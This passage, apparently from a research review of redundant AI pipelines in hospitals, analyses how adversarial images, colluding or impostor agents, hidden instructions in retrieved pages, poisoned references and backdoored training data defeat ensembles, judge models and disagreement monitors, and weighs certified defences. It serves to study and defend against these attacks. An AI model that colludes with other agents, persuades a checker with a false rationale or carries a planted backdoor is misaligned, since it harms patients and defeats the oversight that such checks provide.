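He and colleagues therefore measured how much the attacker had to alter the image. They calculated this distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

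| Defence | Images | Distortion with no defence | Strongest part alone | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Photographs | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| 21 classifiers | Digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | Photographs | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On digits, an attacker needed 23% more distortion to defeat the two squeezing methods together than to defeat colour reduction alone. On photographs, defeating both took less distortion, probably because the search against colour reduction alone had missed some smaller alterations. The figures are therefore best read as upper limits on the distortion an attacker needs.

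He and colleagues call all these distortions small, which is easier to accept for the photographs than for the digits. A distortion of 0.601 on a photograph is equivalent to changing each colour value by about 1% of its range. On a digit, 4.76 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 17% of its range, which a person would probably notice.

They also tested whether images built to evade one detector fooled the other two. The image detector analyzes the picture itself, the inner-layer detector analyzes the classifier's internal activity, and the density detector checks whether activity in the last hidden layer is unusual.

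| Built to evade | Also fools image detector | Also fools inner-layer detector | Also fools density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Images built to fool the inner-layer detector also fooled the image detector 51% of the time and the density detector 92% of the time. Those percentages add up to 143, so at least 43% of the images must have fooled both. An attacker who aimed at only one detector therefore got past all three with those images.

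Images built against the density detector transferred to the other two much less often, at 21% and 18%. Attacking all three together raised the required distortion only from 0.11 to 0.18, so testing transfer only from the density detector might have wrongly suggested that the detectors had usefully different weaknesses.

The attacker in these tests had full access to small classifiers and could adjust each pixel slightly. An attacker cannot change words that finely, so the results apply more directly to scans and skin photographs than to referral letters. The results still disprove the general claim that an attacker cannot fool several different checks at once.

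### Training models to have different weaknesses

Some researchers responded by training the models in a group to make different mistakes. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, train classifiers together so that they agree on the right answer but rank the wrong answers differently. If an altered input pushes each model towards its second choice, the models should vote for different wrong answers.

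To measure diversity, they take the probabilities that each model gives to the wrong answers and scale them into a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

D = det(MᵀM).

D is 0 if two models divide probability among the wrong answers in the same proportions. It is 1 only if no two models give any probability to the same wrong answer. Suppose the wrong answers for methotrexate are "daily" and "monthly". If one model gives them 8% and 2%, and another gives them 2% and 8%, D is about 0.78. If both models give them 8% and 2%, D is 0.

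Under this formula, D is always 0 when there are more models than wrong answers, because at least one model's vector is then a weighted sum of the others. Many clinical checkers can only approve or reject, which leaves just one wrong answer for each case, so two such checkers can never be diverse in this sense.

Pang and colleagues report significantly better resistance to attack with no loss of accuracy on normal images. They tested their defence against seven attack methods published before it, including the strong method on which He and colleagues based their own attacks. A general method can be a fair joint attack if the tester aims it at the group's averaged output, but it is a weaker test than an attack designed to exploit this kind of training.

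The gain that Kariyappa and Qureshi reported is narrower. They built their attacks on a separate set of models, so the gain is a reduction in how well those attacks transfer to the trained group. It does not cover an attacker who has a copy of that group and uses it directly to search for an attack.

A hospital that rents commercial models cannot use either method, because both require training all the models together. It can only choose among finished models and hope that they differ enough.

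### A second model as a check

Foerster and colleagues rely on existing differences of this kind to protect their screen-reading agent. A second model, typically from another company, receives the screenshot, the instruction and the first model's answer, and looks for signs of an attack. They justify this by noting that researchers have seen attacks transfer poorly between diverse models. They call the check a best-effort defence with no formal guarantee.

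They cite as evidence a 2024 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, *Failures to find transferable image jailbreaks between vision-language models*. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break its own rules. A failed search for transferable jailbreaks is useful evidence, but a better search might succeed. Jailbreaking a model is also a different aim from making it misread a button or a scan.

Later evidence is less reassuring. Foerster and colleagues report that by 2025 Aichberger and colleagues had demonstrated ways to attack several vision models with one image. In Maloyan's tests, up to 62.6% of text attacks transferred between open models. Transfer seems to vary widely with the models and the task, so a low rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

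Foerster and colleagues also got past their own second model without relying on transfer. In a demonstration on a drug information website, altered pixels in an advertising banner made the first model click a link to one medicine instead of the natural products database. The first model gave a plausible reason for the click. The second model received that reason, detected only what looked like noise in the banner, and raised no alarm, even though the researchers had set it to accept many false alarms.

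This is one demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate, but it exposes a weakness in any arrangement where a checker reads another model's answer, including the judge and council designs. If the first model's explanation persuades the second, the attacker needs to fool only the first directly. Adding the second model also raised token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

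### Attacks on whole pipelines

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on four fact-checking pipelines using 500 political claims. Each pipeline looks for evidence and then decides whether a claim is true. A system built on GPT-4o reworded each claim while keeping its meaning. It received only the pipeline's verdict and had ten attempts per claim to cause a wrong one.

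They also ran a version that never revised its instructions between attempts. For comparison, they tried four older methods that change individual words or characters. Those methods need probabilities that the pipelines do not reveal, so they built the attacks on a stand-in model and counted on them also working against the pipelines.

| Pipeline | Attack revises its instructions | Instructions stay fixed | Best attack built on a stand-in |
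|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.2% |
| ICL | 30.4% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Verifact | 40.3% | 35.9% | 2.2% |
| ClaimBuster (an older system) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 26.6% |

A developer who tested the three modern pipelines only with the stand-in attacks would have estimated the risk at below 4%. The direct attack succeeded five to eighteen times as often. It also reworded whole sentences, so transfer doesn't explain the entire gap.

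Bethany and colleagues then added a model that simplifies each claim before the pipeline reads it. This cut the attack success rate to 10.6% for ICL and 20.8% for Verifact, but they seem to have tested it on rewordings made to fool the pipelines without the simplifier. An attacker who knew about the simplifier could search for wordings that still work after simplification.

The study attacks the complete system and states the attacker's budget, two things a test of a clinical pipeline needs to do. Its rates don't show how much redundancy improves security, though, because none of the four targets is a single model working alone. The stages also do different jobs, so an attacker may succeed by disrupting just one of them.

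Maloyan's committees are more like a clinical vote. Their members are judge models, which score other models' answers, and the attacker tries to change the verdict. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models.

This is the largest fall in attack success from voting in any of these studies, but Gemma was the most vulnerable open model tested. If seven models as weak as Gemma failed independently, the attack would win a majority vote about 92% of the time. The improvement must therefore come from models that resisted the attack better than Gemma, and Maloyan likewise attributes it to the variety of models. One of the stronger models alone might have provided much of the same protection with a seventh of the compute.

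What the 19.3% measures also depends on what the attacker's search targeted. If the search targeted the committee's verdict, the figure measures joint success. If the search targeted Gemma and the researcher then showed the same text to the other models, the figure measures transfer, and an attack on the committee itself could succeed more often.

### False details in clinical cases

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six clinical models on 300 simulated cases. The researchers wrote each case to include one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition, and doctors validated the cases. A model failed a case if it elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

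The models failed on 66% of cases on average. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average to 44%, and the failure rate of GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the sampling temperature to zero did not significantly reduce failures.

A hospital considering a committee of these six models would need to know how often the same invented detail fooled at least four of them. The separate rates leave this almost completely open. At an average of 66%, a case fools 3.96 of the six models on average. The majority rate is lowest if every case fools either three models or all six. If *q* is the share that fools all six,

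3(1 − *q*) + 6*q* = 3.96, so *q* = 0.32.

It is highest if nearly every case fools exactly four models, which gives 3.96/4 = 0.99. The same reasoning applies to the results with the protective prompt:

| | Average failure rate per model | Lowest possible majority rate | Majority rate if independent | Highest possible majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 66% | 32% | 67% | 99% |
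| Protective prompt | 44% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The independent-failures column assumes all six models have the same failure rate. With the protective prompt, the averages fit both a committee that never fails and one that fails on two thirds of cases. Omar and colleagues gave all the models the same cases, so anyone with the individual answers could count the joint failures directly.

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models from five developers 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which contained an invented element. They classed 13% of the answers as clinically consequential errors, meaning that a clinician who acted on them might change a patient's treatment. These errors were heavily concentrated on the same questions (intra-class correlation 0.83).

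If that correlation applies directly to whether each answer contains a consequential error, then when one model makes such an error, another makes one on the same question about 85% of the time, compared with 13% if their errors were independent. Part of this clustering comes from the scoring rules, because most of these errors could occur only on questions with certain kinds of invented detail. The models' true tendency to fail together is probably lower, but the result does not support treating the five developers' models as independent.

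Both studies used false details fixed in advance. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tested an attacker that could adapt. For each of 16 models, they took 100 MedQA questions that the model had answered correctly. An automated attacker then altered each question over up to five rounds, using six permitted kinds of change and reading the model's replies.

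The typical model ended up wrong on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The most effective single kind of change caused errors 60% of the time on average, so choosing and combining changes made a large difference. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. If one input had a 69% chance of fooling each of five models, independently and with the same wrong answer, that answer would win a majority vote 82% of the time.

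Real pipelines may do better than this. Pan and colleagues attacked one model at a time and tailored the changes to its replies, whereas someone attacking a pipeline needs one version that works on several models. Some changes also altered the question, for example by asking which treatment is *not* appropriate. The models' failures in those cases partly reflect a harder question, so they are a poor guide to how often a false sentence in a letter would succeed.

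### What a valid test needs

A valid test begins with an adaptive attack on the whole pipeline. The attacker should know which models the pipeline uses and how it combines their outputs, and should target the combined result. If the hospital later adds a filter or another checker, the testers should search for new attacks with that part included. Replaying old attacks would repeat the mistake that made feature squeezing look 99.74% accurate.

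The testers should record every component's answer to every attempt, and report joint success as the share of cases in which the attack changed the collective output. They should count wrong answers separately from withheld ones. They also need to decide in advance how the system should respond to an altered case. For example, if a letter mentions a laboratory test that does not exist, the right response may be to question it.

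A test needs to state how many attempts the attacker gets, how much money they have, how much of the record they may alter, and whether they see each component's vote or only the final answer. In the fact-checking study, ten attempts cost the attacker about $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, so a test that allows only one attempt would be unrealistic wherever an attacker can retry.

The same attacker, with the same budget and cases, should then attack a single model, starting a new search for inputs that fool it. The fairest choice is the model the hospital would otherwise use alone, which will often be the strongest member of the committee. Only this comparison measures the security gain, which a hospital can then weigh against the overhead ratio.

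The test also has to be large enough to support its claim. If an attack fails in all *N* independent cases, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases with no successes, and showing that it is as low as 0.032%, the figure for five independent models that must all agree, takes about 9,400.

The smaller test would cost about $225 to $285 and the larger one $7,000 to $9,000, assuming ten attempts per case, five Sonnet calls per attempt and the attacker's costs from the fact-checking study. These figures exclude the single-model comparison. A company that sells such a pipeline to hospitals could afford either test. Even a perfect score would apply only to the kind of attack tested, and a more capable attacker might still succeed.

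## Attacks through what the components share

An attacker who cannot find a letter that fools five models may be able to change something that all five depend on. The models may read one another's messages, consult the same drug reference, learn from the same training data or run on one supplier's servers, and a single program or judge usually combines their answers. An attacker may therefore need to take over far fewer components than there are votes, so counting votes can overstate how secure the system is.

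### Messages between models

When one model reads the others' answers before deciding, an attacker can mislead it by making the others agree on a wrong answer. *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) tests this with a language model that plays a doctor and answers medication questions after reading advice from assistant models. The attacker controls every assistant and has them all recommend the same wrong drug, citing vague "updated protocols" or safety concerns. For chronic hypertension, where the expected answer was lisinopril 10 mg once a day, four assistants recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and the doctor model prescribed it.

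The main test used 50 questions and four assistants, mostly with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B:

| How the doctor decides | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Adopts the assistants' answer if more than three agree | 100% |
| Follows an instruction to respect the majority | 98% |
| Reasons independently | 98% |
| Respects the majority, but a verifier checks the prescription | 0% |

No assistant was honest, so the test can't show whether an honest majority would have protected the doctor. The 100% follows from the rule, because four assistants that always agree will always meet a threshold of three.

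The result for the independent doctor is harder to interpret. Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the expected answer, including a different dose, as a successful attack, and this doctor often named the right drug at the wrong dose. But the hypertension question doesn't give the patient's age, kidney function or other medicines, and guidelines accept several classes of drug as a first treatment. The results tables include no run without an attack, so the doctor might have failed many of these questions anyway. Smaller trials on single questions also suggest this. With only two colluding assistants, the independent doctor still gave a wrong answer, while the doctor told to follow the majority did not.

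The verifier's perfect score was close to guaranteed because it relied on the same expected answers that the researchers used for scoring, which they acknowledge as a limitation. ChatGPT had generated those answers along with the questions. A hospital with the correct answer to every question would not need the doctor or the assistants. Real guidelines have gaps, and if one covered 70% of the questions and the verifier were always right on those, the attack would still succeed on 98% of the other 30%, or 29% of all questions. The verifier also gives attackers a new target, because anyone who can change the guideline can change the verdict.

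In this design the attacker needs four assistants, or only one administrator's account if the hospital runs all four from it.

Collusion worked much less often in a test that included honest models. In *MADBench* (2026), three of five debating agents gave the same wrong answer, and the attack success rate was 28.3%. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. A simple majority vote would normally release whatever answer three of five agents agree on, so how a system picks its final answer probably matters more than whether the colluders persuade the honest agents. Better arguments, which *MADBench* did not test, may persuade more of them.

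A single malicious agent can still do damage, especially if every agent reads everything it writes. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) replaced one of five GPT-4o agents with a malicious one and sent the group harmful medical requests. Another model scored the safety of the discussion or final verdict. The score fell by 9.6% when all the agents shared one message board, and by 2.7% when they exchanged messages directly, with no common board or leader.

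Further rounds of discussion made some layouts much worse. In groups with a leader, the safety score for the first 100 tokens fell by 6.0% after one round and 17.2% after three, while decentralised groups lost only 2 to 3% throughout. Adding honest agents helped; on the shared board, the overall score fell by 13.4% with three agents and by 8.4% with six.

These scores are a rough measure of an attacker's influence on the answer. For the shared board and the decentralised groups, the scoring model read the whole discussion, including the malicious agent's own messages. Some of the fall in scores may therefore come from those messages, even if they did not influence the other agents.

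Chen and colleagues also tried a defence that gives each agent a personality questionnaire, monitors those with suspicious scores and isolates any that then misbehave. The defence raised the shared board's score from 69.1 to 76.0, about its level before the attack. But an attacker who knew about the questionnaire could tell the agent to answer it innocently.

### The combining step

One agent can decide the result of a pipeline that contains many. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a general-purpose pipeline of ten agents in five layers. A coordinator receives the task and a planner divides it up. Four agents do the research, analysis and coding, two review the work, and two more write and check the final answer. The researchers ran this same architecture with three models: GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

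| Attack | What counted as success | Success across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a retrieved page | The text passes through at least two agents unflagged | 61–72% |
| False plans or review verdicts | The coordinator accepts them without checking | 79–83% |
| False signals that the task is complete | The agents follow less than half of the plan | 81–86% |
| Impostors in place of real agents | Later agents accept and forward their output | 76–78% |

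The coordinator did not require several agents to agree before it accepted a result, so one false result could be enough. Bappy and colleagues found the same weakness in 78 of 147 recorded benchmark runs of other agent systems, with no attacker present. In the methotrexate vote, the equivalent is a counting program that releases the first answer it receives, so an attacker needs to control one model instead of three. An attacker who controls the counting program, or a judge that replaces it, doesn't need to control any of the models.

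Changing the model made little difference to some outcomes. Each attack's success rate varied by 2 to 11 percentage points across models, and hidden instructions and false verdicts typically passed through four to six agents. The pipeline also rarely recovered. Its best recovery rate was 22%, with Sonnet against impostors, and with every model it recovered less than 10% of the time from hidden instructions or false completion signals.

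The accuracy of the final answers depended more on the model. Every attack lowered it below the attack-free level of 80%, but Sonnet always kept the most accuracy and GPT-5-mini the least, even though GPT-5-mini had done better without an attack. Impostors caused less damage than expected from their success rate, because the reviewing agents filtered out some of their output.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability belongs to the architecture and not to the model. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they tested only one architecture. Their formula for attack success contains no term for the model, but this is because they define success as a missing check between agents. Their comparison of success rates across attacks is also weak, because they define success differently for each attack. The results support the narrower conclusion that changing the model did little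 to stop false messages from spreading in a pipeline that didn't check them, but did affect how much harm those messages caused.

### The reference source

If five models copy their answer from one drug reference, an attacker who controls the entry controls all five votes. The attacker may not have to alter the genuine entry. *Safeguarding large language models* describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which an attack that added five texts to a database for each target question succeeded 90% of the time. *ToxicRAG* (2026) limits the attacker to one added document per question. The search tool must retrieve that document, and the model must then base its answer on it.

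Models often choose an altered guideline over the genuine one. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 simulated hospital cases. Each case came with a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy containing one planted change, and the model had to choose the more trustworthy version. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of the 10,500 decisions, where guessing would give 50%. They did worse than guessing when the change affected a dose (54.2%) or removed a drug warning (61.7%). These two rates are less certain than the overall figure, because the published counts for the different types of change add up to 12,002 decisions instead of 10,500.

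The models chose the altered copy 63.3% of the time when it was the first excerpt and 17.7% when it was the second. In a pipeline, one search tool may set the order for every model. If five models each independently followed an altered copy at the top of the list 63.3% of the time, a majority would follow it 74% of the time. The vote would then help the attacker, as it would with any attack that fools each model more than half the time.

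The models in this test could compare the two versions, which would be impossible if an attacker overwrote the hospital's only copy. A verifier like the one in the medication study would then enforce the altered dose and overrule any model that gave the correct one.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares the effect of giving a false fact to one agent with that of giving it to all of them. Three copies of a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, debated 114 questions from a moral judgement benchmark. Their accuracy was 87.7% with no false information, 71.9% when one agent received a false fact and 55.3% when all three did. Separate sources therefore roughly halved the loss in accuracy, but some loss remained because the misinformed agent could still influence the other two.

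Discussion can also make a misleading source more harmful. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) added one true but misleading sentence to the evidence that every agent read. It selected teams so that half were right and half wrong before the debate, and afterwards 59.5% were wrong. Changes from right to wrong were five times as common as corrections, so debate overturned about 24% of the right decisions and corrected about 5% of the wrong ones. On ordinary exam questions, the GPT-4 council had corrected wrong majorities more often than it overturned right ones. The results may differ because the agents here had all read the same misleading sentence, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

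A model can be more accurate with a poisoned source than with no source. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested GPT-4o on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Retrieving similar cases raised its accuracy from 67.4% to 89.6%, and the stronger of two attacks lowered it to 77.9%. But on images of colon polyps, the same attack cut accuracy from 70.2% to 39.6%. Average accuracy can also hide a targeted attack, because a drug reference with one false methotrexate entry would still improve the answers to nearly every other question.

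### Training data

In a backdoor attack, an attacker alters training samples so that the model gives wrong answers when an input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or mark. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 security studies and reports that 100 to 500 altered samples were enough to plant a backdoor, which typically worked on at least 60% of inputs containing the trigger. In the image classifiers used in radiology and pathology, it worked on 70 to 95%. These are laboratory results, and many come from general text or everyday photographs instead of medical data.

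A larger training set seems to offer little protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents they needed stayed nearly constant across that range. Abtahi and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure. If training passes over the data three to five times, 250 altered samples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the trigger, however much clean data there is. Clean samples rarely contain the trigger, so they probably do little to reverse its effect. It is less clear whether the same numbers apply to the largest commercial models, because the published tests stop at 13 billion parameters.

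Abtahi and colleagues describe eight hypothetical attacks on hospitals. In one, an insider adds about 250 altered images to a set of a million, and a model trained on the set misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. In another, 200 to 500 paid impostors visit clinics with scripted histories, which enter the records used to train later models. The researchers rate their confidence in the impostor scenario as low. Their estimates of how long such attacks would go unnoticed, often 6 to 12 months or more, are expert judgement.

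Poisoning can work without a trigger. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. A filter that compared responses with a database of biomedical facts caught 91.9% of the unsafe ones, although about 19% of its alarms were false. The filter can work even if every model has learned the same error, as long as the attacker hasn't also altered the database.

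In each of these attacks, the attacker needs to tamper with only one dataset to gain the vote of every model that learned the error from it. Some training methods come with a proof that the result of the vote won't change if the number of altered training samples stays below a certain limit, but a hospital that rents finished models can't use these methods.

### Watching for unusual disagreement

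The security monitor that Abtahi and colleagues propose for MEDLEY depends on a poisoned model disagreeing with clean ones whenever the trigger appears. The hospital would first record how often its models disagree in normal use. It would then look for an increase concentrated in one group of patients, one period or one type of decision. Staff would investigate these patterns instead of every disagreement.

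Suppose the trigger appears in 0.5% of patients and makes one model give a wrong answer for 70% of them. Abtahi and colleagues note that expert radiologists disagree on about 3 to 5% of cases, so assume that the models normally disagree on 4%. The attack raises the overall rate to only about 4.3%. A hospital that sees 200 patients a day would need about 108 days of data for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. Among patients with the trigger, however, disagreement rises from 4% to 71%. The hospital would see ten of these patients in about ten days, and they would produce about seven disagreements instead of the usual 0.4.

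The monitor therefore works far better if the hospital groups its patients correctly. This is easier when the trigger is a recorded characteristic, such as age, than when it is a turn of phrase in a referral letter. Searching through many groups also produces more false alarms. The normal disagreement rate of 4% comes from human experts, and language models may disagree much more. If the normal rate were 23%, the share of terms without a majority in the Binghamton vote, detecting the overall increase would take about two years.

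Disagreement monitoring fails if the models share the poisoned source. If all five learned from the same altered dataset or started from the same poisoned base model, they may all give the planted answer, and the disagreement rate stays flat. Abtahi and colleagues also suggest comparing a model with its own earlier versions, but this would miss any poison that entered before the oldest version the hospital kept.

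The monitor is still only a proposal. Abtahi and colleagues label every configuration unvalidated, and they have not measured the monitor's false alarm rate or how much work it would create for clinicians.

### Suppliers

In one of the constructed scenarios, an attacker plants a backdoor in a commercial medical base model by adding 1,000 to 2,000 altered samples to the vendor's training data. Between 50 and 200 institutions buy the model and train it further on their own records, but the backdoor survives. Abtahi and colleagues cite research on backdoors that persist through further training, but the number of institutions is their own projection. They recommend comparing models from several vendors, which should reveal the problem if only one vendor's models are affected.

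With a majority vote of five models, the protection depends on how the hospital divides them among suppliers:

| Models from each supplier | Suppliers the attacker must compromise for three votes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 3 |

These counts assume that the suppliers are separate. Two vendors may have adapted the same open model, and a cloud platform that runs all five models is a supplier they all share. Developing a model in-house doesn't solve the problem, because hospitals usually start from someone else's base model and software.

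### The smallest set of parts to compromise

An analyst can find how many components an attacker needs by listing every combination whose takeover would change the collective output, then looking for the smallest. The attack trees in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, which map attacks on a healthcare assistant, are well suited to this. An attacker needs only one branch at an "or" node but every branch at an "and" node.

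For the methotrexate vote, the tree starts with an "or" node. An attacker who wants the pipeline to release "daily" can alter the drug reference, alter the program that counts the votes, or take over three of the five models. The last option is an "and" node because the attacker needs all three models, and there are ten ways to choose them. The smallest set of parts the attacker must compromise therefore contains only one part, although the aggregation rule requires three votes.

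The same framework scores how easy each attack is. An "or" node takes the score of its easiest branch, and an "and" node takes the score of its hardest. Under this rule, taking over three equally protected models is no harder than taking over one. This underestimates the difficulty if the models are separate, but is about right if one password opens all three.

The size of the smallest set doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed, because some parts are better protected than others. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over each model, a 1% chance of altering each drug reference and a 0.1% chance of altering each counting program, all independently. Assume the models copy whatever the reference contains. The lookup tool counts as part of the reference. The patient's letter is also shared, but in this example the attacker doesn't alter it.

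| Pipeline | Smallest set that forces "daily" | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, majority vote, one reference | 1 | 1.2% |
| Five models, unanimous vote, one reference | 1 | 1.1% |
| Nine models, majority vote, one reference | 1 | 1.1% |
| Five models, majority vote, two references that must agree | 1 (the counting program) | 0.23% |
| The same, with two counting programs that must agree | 2 | 0.13% |

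Adding four models, or requiring all five to agree, barely changes the risk, because most of it comes from the reference they share. A second reference cuts the risk by about four fifths and might add only one lookup and some extra text to read. The benefit depends on the two references having separate publishers and access controls. If both copy their entries from the same database, an attacker still has to alter only that database.

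Requiring two references to agree also makes it easier to block an answer, because an attacker can make them conflict by altering either one. The chance of this is about 2%, twice the chance of altering a particular reference. If the pipeline shows the clinician the conflicting entries instead of just withholding the answer, the clinician can check the dose with a pharmacist.

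## Guarantees that do not assume independent errors

The security calculations so far depend on how often components fail together, which is hard to measure and can change with each new attack. Some designs avoid this dependence by limiting how many votes an attacker can affect, then checking whether changing that many votes could overturn the result. If "weekly" leads "daily" by 34 votes to 10 and an attacker switches 11 votes, "weekly" still wins by 23 to 21. This holds regardless of how the attacker chose those votes or whether the models share weaknesses.

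Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. It covers every attack within the stated limit, including attacks not yet invented. It guarantees only that the answer will not change, so if the wrong answer, "daily", leads by 34 to 10, the certificate protects that answer equally well.

### Outvoting captured components

Engineers have long used this kind of counting for computers that may break or be taken over by an attacker. A majority vote among 2f + 1 components gives the right answer even when an attacker controls f of them, as long as all the others answer correctly and the attacker cannot alter the program that counts the votes. Five models can therefore tolerate two that an attacker controls, even if those two coordinate perfectly.

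Without a trusted counter, each component has to collect the votes itself, and a captured component can send different answers to different components. Suppose three hospitals share a pipeline and run one model each. Hospital A sends "weekly" to B and "daily" to C. When B and C compare what they received, B cannot tell whether A sent two answers or C is misreporting the one it got. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that components exchanging unsigned messages need at least 3f + 1 members to guarantee agreement when f of them are captured. Tolerating two captured models then takes seven models instead of five, which adds 40% to the compute. Digital signatures make the extra models unnecessary if messages arrive on time, because B can then see both of A's signed answers.

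Both counts assume that every component outside the attacker's control is correct, but language models often share wrong beliefs. If an attacker controls two of five models, the attack succeeds when at least one of the other three writes "daily" by mistake. Suppose each of those three makes that mistake in 20% of cases. The attack then succeeds in 49% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 20% if they always err together.

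Certificates based on the actual vote are more useful, because the models' own mistakes already show up in the count and reduce the lead.

### Models trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, build such a certificate for poisoned training data. They split the training set into partitions and train one model on each. They assign each sample to a partition with a hash function, a fixed rule that computes a number from the sample alone, so adding or removing one sample doesn't move any other. It changes only one partition, and therefore at most one model and one vote. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort the samples and fix the random seeds.

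A switched vote takes one from the leader and gives one to the runner-up, so it cuts the lead by two. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer survives at least

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2⌋

changed votes, where the brackets mean rounding down. The 34-to-10 vote therefore survives 11 added samples. It survives only five altered ones, because altering a sample amounts to removing it and adding a different one, which can affect two partitions.

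In one of the hypothetical hospital attacks described earlier, an insider adds about 250 images to a training set of a million. If the images all fall in different partitions, the right answer is guaranteed to win only if it led by more than 500 votes before the attack. That takes more than 500 models even if they all agree. If 80% of the models are right and the rest all make the same mistake, it takes about 835. An insider who alters 250 existing images can change up to 500 votes, so the hospital would need more than 1,000 models even if they all agreed.

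With 501 models, each would learn from about 2,000 of the million images, so training them all need not cost 501 times as much as training one. But every case would then need 501 answers, which would cost $4.51 at the earlier Sonnet price of $0.009 per call. A hospital would have to train its own small models instead, and these should be cheaper to run.

Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Models that learn from less data make more mistakes, which shrinks the lead that the certificate depends on:

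| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Colour photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Colour photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Colour photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

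The last column gives the number of added or removed samples at which half of the test images are still both correct and certified. This number exceeds 250 only for handwritten digits, which a model can learn fairly well from about 50 examples. For photographs, using 250 models instead of 50 made the guarantee weaker. Medical scans are probably closer to photographs than to digits, but Levine and Feizi did not test any scans.

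The guarantee is much stronger against an attacker who can change only the labels. All the models can then learn general features from the whole set of images, while each uses only the labels in its own partition. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89.0% accurate with no attack, and for half of the photographs it was correct and guaranteed to stay correct with up to 392 changed labels. The guarantee might apply to a hospital whose scans come straight from the scanner, if an attacker can reach only the typed diagnoses, but it would not cover altered scans.

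Nor does the guarantee hold if all 501 models start from the same poisoned base model.

Better voting schemes may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned samples any method can tolerate is roughly proportional to the size of the training set divided by the number of samples needed to learn the task. If so, voting across partitions is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible. Large improvements would require more data or models that need fewer examples.

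### Reading documents one at a time

Similar counting can protect a pipeline against false documents in its reference source, and it works with rented models. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which gives a model one retrieved passage at a time and combines the separate answers, so a planted passage can affect only one of them. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and can write anything in a limited number of passages.

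Suppose the search tool returns ten passages, and an attacker plants one that pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage off the list. Of the nine genuine passages that remain, six count as votes for "weekly", two count as votes for "daily", and one doesn't mention the schedule. The planted passage can add only one vote to "daily", so "weekly" still wins by six votes to three.

Written answers are harder to count because their wording varies. One version of RobustRAG counts each keyword at most once per answer and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. Another adds the probabilities that the separate readings give to each possible next token. No probability can exceed 1, so one passage has limited influence on the total. Adding would also have protected the five specialists in the earlier example, where multiplying let one extreme probability outweigh four confident ones.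 The totals would have been 3.6 for "weekly" and 1.4 for "daily".

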